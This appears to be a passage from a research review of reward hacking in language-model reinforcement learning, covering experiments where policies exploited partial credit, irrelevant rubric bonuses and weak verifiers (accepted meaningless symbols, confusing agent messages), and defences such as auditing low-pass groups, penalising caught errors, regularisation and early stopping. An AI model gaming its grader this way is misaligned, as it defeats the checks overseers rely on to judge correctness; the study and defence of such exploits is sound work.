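Soft scores may also make tricks easier to learn. If a trick works only when the policy carries it out fully, a verdict gives no reward until the policy happens to do so. A soft score can reward partial attempts and so lead the policy to the full version.

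All of this applies when the verdict comes from a fixed cut-off on the judge's score. If the verdict is instead a yes or no sampled from the judge, it rewards the same tricks as the soft score, with more noise.

### Which of these effects experiments have measured

Rewards for failed answers have done measurable harm. In *Agnostics* (2025), Qwen3-4B was trained to write programs in Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran but gave a wrong output. The partial reward rose faster than the full one, and the model often wrote programs that ignored the problem, which is direct evidence that it exploited the partial credit. It also did worse on Lua tests than a sister model trained in Fortran, though that isn't a clean comparison.

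*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares partial credit with all-or-nothing verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions at once. It earned 0.5 for each instruction it followed under partial credit, and 1 for following both or 0 otherwise under the all-or-nothing reward. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. The grader made no mistakes, so the policy earned its partial credit without exploiting grading errors. In the VeriGate experiments, by contrast, wrong answers earned high graded rewards by exploiting faults in the step-level scorer.

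The best evidence that policies exploit a grader's preference for polish comes from deliberately biased graders. The closest match is the hedging experiment, in which the reward model preferred hedged answers to equally correct unhedged ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to a rubric score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or certain words. Under GRPO, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation tended to start sooner when good answers already had the feature more often.

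Exploiting the bonuses reduced the policies' ability. Policies trained on medical questions without a bonus scored 47.4% on HealthBench, while those trained with the three exploited bonuses scored 36.1% to 44.4%. But wrong answers could also earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding polish on correct answers.

Policies have also exploited the models that produce verdicts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained on maths learned to get isolated symbols and meaningless text accepted by a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a pass-or-fail verifier that used a language model to compare messages. The agents learned to send confusing messages that passed without containing an answer.

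None of these experiments tests whether policies favour wrong answers that only just pass, though it follows from the arithmetic that crossing a cut-off earns a reward. None of the studies compared training on an exploitable judge's scores with training on the same judge's verdicts while tracking true correctness, so it is still unclear which reward leads to more exploitation overall.

### Auditing some of the answers

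If the verifier's verdicts don't show its mistakes, the trainer needs another source of information about correctness. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to apply an accurate but resource-intensive check to only some of the answers that a less intensive check has passed. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code, where the model writes both a solution to a number puzzle and the test for it. At the start of training in both cases, about a quarter of the answers passed the less intensive check without solving the problem.

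The reward for a caught error turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose two of eight answers pass the cheap check and both are accepted errors, each with an advantage of +1.73. If the audit gives them the reward of an ordinary failure, all eight rewards are equal and the group produces no update. Li and colleagues instead placed a caught error as far below a failure as a pass is above it:

reward for a caught error = 2 × reward for a failure − reward for a pass

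The two errors then get −1.73, and training makes them less likely.

The choice of answers to audit mattered too. A wrong answer that is the only one in its group to pass has an advantage of +2.65, but a wrong answer that passes along with six others has only +0.38. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes. The table shows the results on LeetCode when they audited a third of all passes and used the larger penalty.

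| Answers audited | Accepted errors in the last ten steps (% of answers) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Single passes chosen at random | 45.6–55.8 |
| Groups chosen at random | 36.3–51.7 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | Close to 0 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many audits as the random methods, because the number of passes fell as the errors disappeared. Auditing a fifth of the passes was still enough, but a tenth was not. With the ordinary failure reward, choosing groups by number of passes didn't help. When Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step, accepted errors remained at 46.4% if they chose the groups with the fewest passes and 42.5% if they chose groups at random.

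Fewer accepted errors didn't always mean more correct answers. On new LeetCode problems, accuracy was about the same whether Li and colleagues chose groups at random or by number of passes. On Countdown-Code, accuracy was 5.3 points higher when they chose by number of passes, but only one run compared the two methods.

Random audits worked in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. On the digit task, auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when Moya and colleagues audited all of them. They gave each caught error more weight to make up for the answers they didn't audit, and applied a separate correction that was never small compared with the GRPO step. Li and colleagues found that random audits with extra weight also worked on Countdown-Code, but accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than with their own method, apparently because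 the updates were noisier.

The expensive check was exact in both studies. If it were flawed, it would push the policy towards answers that both checks wrongly accept. Both studies also audited binary verdicts. Soft scores don't produce passes to count, but the same reasoning suggests first auditing the answers with the largest positive advantages.

### Defences that don't need audits

Some defences only limit how far the policy can exploit the grader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K with a small judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply, while test accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty limited this, as did gradient regularisation, which steers the policy away from places where small changes have a large effect on the reward. Gradient regularisation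 gave the better final accuracy and let a weaker judge match a stronger one.

Neither method adds information about correctness, so the proof about training logs applies to both. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, accepted errors kept growing despite gradient regularisation.

Stopping training early is another option. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's scores peaked. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising past that point. The method needs no outside judge, but it relies on the policy writing better answers when the rubric is in its prompt. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap can shrink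 while the answers get worse.

A trainer can also fix a known weakness. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit they had seen by adding a general check on the style of the agents' messages.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing the grader before training. They had it score pairs of prepared explanations, some padded, and counted how often it preferred the worse one. They also checked whether its scores were too high or too low on average. For the same amount of ranking error, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage in the original runs and 3.2 times as much in the repeats, although the second figure is very uncertain. The test can detect only the tricks included in it, and it needs examples whose true quality is known.
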